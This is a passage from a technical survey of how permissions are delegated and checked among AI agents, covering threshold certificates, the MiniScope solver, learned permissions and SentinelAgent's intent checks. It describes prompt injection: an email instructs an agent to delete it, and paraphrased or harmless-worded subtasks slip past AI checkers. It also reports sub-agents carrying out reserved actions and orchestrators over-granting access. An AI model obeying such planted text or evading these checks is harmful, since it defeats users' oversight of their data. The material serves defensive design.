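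A file can't sign requests, however, so something the verifier trusts, most obviously the harness, must confirm that the requesting agent is running from that file. The method suits a reader that does the same job every day, because the user can examine the file once, but it works much less well for an orchestrator that writes new instructions for each subtask.

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) ties certificates to the agent's model and tools but not to the instructions it receives from users. Zhou adds a hash of the tool list to X.509 certificates. The hash covers each tool's identifier, version, code and permissions. The verifier hashes the agent's current list and refuses access if the two hashes differ. Suppose the user has approved a type of reader whose only tool reads files. If that reader later acquires a web browser from a plugin store, it loses access to the files until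 a person or organization authorizes it again. The agent's memory and conversation can change freely because the hash doesn't cover them.

The check has several limits:

- For closed-source tools, Zhou hashes only the public description, so a supplier can change what the tool does without changing the hash.
- The verifier needs an accurate list of the tools that the agent is running. A compromised harness could keep sending the old list.
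- Harmless updates also change the hash, so somebody has to approve each one.

Zhou's certificates name the agent's own model and list the allowed models. No delegator can add to the list, so a user could exclude models like GPT-5.4 Nano, whose sub-agents carried out reserved actions far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's in the MasDrift tests. Confirming which model is running requires either special hardware or replaying the agent's work to see whether the same model gives the same output.

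Whoever approves an agent type has to know what it needs. A reader type that serves many subtasks will probably have the tools that the most demanding one requires. The tool list also doesn't determine which files the orchestrator assigns to each reader.

### Requiring a second signature

An SPKI certificate can list N subjects and require at least K of them to grant its permission to the same key before that key can use it. Ellison and colleagues call this a threshold subject. The SPKI module in *9ferno*, a descendant of the Inferno operating system, has data types for threshold subjects and object hashes.

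Suppose the user wants a policy service, P, to agree to every grant of file access. The user makes the orchestrator and P a 2-of-2 threshold subject:

| Signed by | Subject | May delegate | Permission | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | O and P together | yes | read files under /data/ | 09:00–17:00 |
| Orchestrator, O | R | no | read files under /data/ | 10:00–12:00 |
| Policy service, P | R | no | read files under /data/sales/ | 10:00–11:00 |

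The verifier reduces the orchestrator's branch and P's branch separately. Both end with the reader's key, R, so it intersects the results and gets (Self, R, no, read files under /data/sales/, 10:00–11:00). If either signature is missing, or the two certificates name different keys, the reader gets no access.

P can correct an excessive grant without the orchestrator having to change it, because P's own certificate limits the result. P can also refuse to sign for any key that the harness hasn't registered as a reader's, which stops the orchestrator from granting the permission to a second key of its own. The threshold therefore closes the loophole in SPKI's constrained delegation without requiring the verifier to interpret patterns.

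The orchestrator can't use the permission by itself either. If it also needs to read files, the user can sign a separate certificate for it with the delegation flag off.

Delegation stops whenever P is unavailable, which loses part of the advantage of offline certificates. Adding a second policy service with its own key and requiring two of three signatures would keep delegation running, but the two services could then grant file access without the orchestrator. Running two copies of P with the same key avoids this problem. The orchestrator's key and P's key should be stored separately, since a thief who obtained both could sign anything within the user's limits.

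A second signature helps only if P has some information about the subtask. If P signs whatever the orchestrator requests, the user gains only an extra log entry. To decide what to grant, P could apply fixed rules by agent type, calculate the grant from a plan, or have a language model judge the grant.

### Computing the smallest grant

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) calculates the grant from the agent's plan. It uses OAuth scopes, the named bundles of permissions that services such as Gmail offer to outside applications. The agent submits the calls it intends to make, and ordinary software looks for the set of scopes that covers them all with the lowest total weight, where a scope's weight is the number of operations it allows.

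Suppose a reader has to list the events in a calendar and open one of them. The calendar offers three scopes:

| Scope | Operations allowed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | list events, list calendars | 2 |
| B | open an event, read settings | 2 |
| C | list events, open an event, read time zones | 3 |

For two calls, choosing the narrowest scope for each gives scopes A and B, which together allow four operations. Scope C covers both calls and allows only three. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations are available through more than one path in the hierarchy of scopes, so choosing a scope for each call separately often isn't enough to minimize what the agent is allowed to do.

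Zhu and colleagues solve this as an integer program. Let c_v be the cost of scope v, and let x_v be 1 if the software selects that scope and 0 if it doesn't. The software minimizes

Σ c_v x_v

subject to Σ x_v ≥ 1 for every planned call, where this second sum includes only the scopes that cover the call. The user then approves any new scopes once, for the session or permanently, or refuses them. Separate software keeps the user's credentials away from the agent and checks each call against the approved scopes.

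Zhu and colleagues compared the solver with language models that received the same plan and a list of which scopes allow which operations. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found the smallest grant in 70 to 83 percent of cases, and two open models did so in 20 to 34 percent. For tasks that involved several services, GPT-5's grants allowed on average 1.12 times as many operations as the solver's, and Qwen3-30B's allowed 2.19 times as many. The tasks were synthetic but used the real permissions of ten services. Newer models would probably do better.

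These models didn't have to predict what the task would require, because the plan already listed the calls. Ordinary software is suited to matching known calls to permissions, and it was also faster. On tasks with several services, an agent took 4.91 seconds without the check, 5.23 with the solver and 20.5 when GPT-5 chose the scopes.

People also choose excessive scopes. Zhu and colleagues found six connectors for ChatGPT and Claude that requested more access than their listed functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions covering 50 operations when it needed only 32. The extra access let it change and delete email, although the interface described it as read-only.

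The solver finds the smallest grant for a plan, even if the plan is bad. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to reply to an email, and the email contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan. The solver correctly works out that this requires full access to Gmail, and only the user's refusal stops the deletion. If the user had already approved a scope that includes deletion, the system wouldn't prompt them again. The solver's measure of a grant's size also doesn't reflect harm, so deleting email counts the same as listing it.

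In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm 18 to 60 percent of requests, depending on how cautious they were. At that rate, a user with twenty sub-agents would soon be approving requests without thinking.

MiniScope covers single agents and leaves multi-agent systems to future work. A harness could extend the idea by asking a new sub-agent for a plan, calculating the smallest grant that covers the plan within the orchestrator's limits, and having P sign it. The sub-agent would then have to know in advance what the subtask requires. A reader sub-agent may not know which files it needs until it has opened the first one, so it would need a small initial grant and a way to request more.

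### Learning permissions from written procedures

*From Procedures to Permissions* draws on agent skills, which are packages of instructions and files that teach an agent a kind of task. A skill's procedure often specifies the tools and files for each step, which a log of a finished task doesn't reliably reveal. The training method has four steps:

1. A language model, GLM-5.2, reads a skill and writes a realistic task with a detailed procedure.
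2. A teacher model follows the procedure, creating sub-agents and choosing each one's permissions.
3. GLM-5.2 judges the results and discards runs with errors, which left 2,871 of 4,413.
4. The student model trains on the remaining runs without seeing the procedures, so it must learn to infer permissions from the task.

The paper tested Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on ClawArena-Team, with the same measures of precision that Xiong and colleagues used:

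| Training | Tasks completed | Tool precision | File precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 45.0% | 59.9% | 35.4% |
| Full method | 56.6% | 73.3% | 59.5% |
| Teacher didn't see the procedure | 53.5% | 63.6% | 38.3% |
| No filtering of bad runs | 49.2% | 57.7% | 30.5% |
| Permissions removed from the examples | 40.7% | 50.9% | 27.0% |
| Another dataset, on agents working together | 48.1% | 55.2% | 22.4% |

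The full method improved both permissions and task success, so the better permissions didn't come simply from granting less. Training on the dataset about agents working together raised task success but made file permissions much less precise. Training an orchestrator only for task success may therefore make it worse at delegating.

In one test case, the orchestrator had to decide whether satellite images showed a real change in a boundary. The original model gave an image analyst the whole image folder and three tools, and completed four of the five rounds of questions. The trained model gave the analyst two images, a data file and one tool, and completed all five rounds.

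The filtering depends on GLM-5.2's judgement. GPT-6 Sol agreed with it 91 percent of the time on a sample of 100 runs, but both models could make the same mistake, and the paper doesn't compare either with human reviewers.

A skill's author supplies the knowledge during training, but the orchestrator has to apply it to each new subtask alone. Training improves the orchestrator's choices but doesn't limit them. About 40 percent of the files the trained model granted still went unused, and nothing prevents a planted instruction from changing its next grant. The orchestrator still needs an upper limit on its grants, enforced by the verifier.

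### Checking a subtask against the user's goal

Patil (2026), in *SentinelAgent*, has a central service sign every delegation, so agents can't sign grants themselves. The service refuses any grant that exceeds the delegating agent's own permissions. It also checks whether the subtask fits the user's original goal:

1. A filter searches the description for suspicious words such as "exfiltrate".
2. A small language model judges whether the subtask contradicts the goal.
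3. If the model finds a contradiction but the description contains ordinary work words, such as "verify" or "calculate", and no suspicious ones, the service lets it through.

The last step prevents many false alarms, but an attacker can exploit it by choosing harmless words.

The language model detected 1.7 percent of malicious subtasks without extra training and 88.3 percent after training on 190 examples of government work. But the intent check caught only 3 of 23 carefully paraphrased attacks.

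Patil also wrote eight requests that fit both an innocent and a harmful purpose. "Compile veteran outreach data for partner organizations" could mean supporting veterans or selling their data to insurers. Before training, the model found no contradiction in any of the eight, and the keyword filter flagged none. A better model wouldn't solve this, because the wording is the same for both purposes.

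The whole system stopped all 150 attacks in Patil's benchmark and blocked none of the 366 legitimate cases. Two fixed lists, one of permitted calls and one of permitted output types, stopped all the attacks even without the intent check. Patil designed both the benchmark and the defence, and built the attacks so that one of these checks could catch them. An attack that used a permitted call, returned a permitted output type and had an innocent description would get through.

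SentinelAgent has a more basic gap in enforcing least privilege, because it doesn't compare the requested permissions with the subtask. It compares the permissions with the parent's and the subtask with the user's goal. Suppose the orchestrator requests all four permissions for a reader that will "summarize the sales files". The service would sign, because the permissions don't exceed the orchestrator's own and the subtask fits the goal.

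A more capable language model could make that comparison, but planted text might mislead it too. Tomašev and colleagues' list of threats to delegation includes an agent using prompt injection to subvert the AI critic that checks its work. The harness can reduce the risk by showing the checker only the user's request, the subtask and the proposed permissions, not files or tool results. But the orchestrator writes the subtask description, so an instruction planted earlier could still reach the checker through it.

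Checkers can also be too strict. Suresh and Gao compared AgentCap, using handwritten policies, with Progent, using policies that a language model generated for each task. With GPT-4o and no attacks, agents completed 78.35 percent of tasks under AgentCap and 68.04 percent under Progent. The generated policies often allowed only the argument values the policy-generating model had predicted, so they blocked legitimate calls.

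Patil describes the central service as a single point of trust, because an attacker who controls it can grant anything. Patil therefore simulated three copies of the service and required two of them to sign each grant. The system kept working when one copy crashed or produced bad signatures, and it refused to issue grants when two failed. This protects against a broken or compromised copy, but a paraphrase that gets past one copy would get past all three if they run the same language model.
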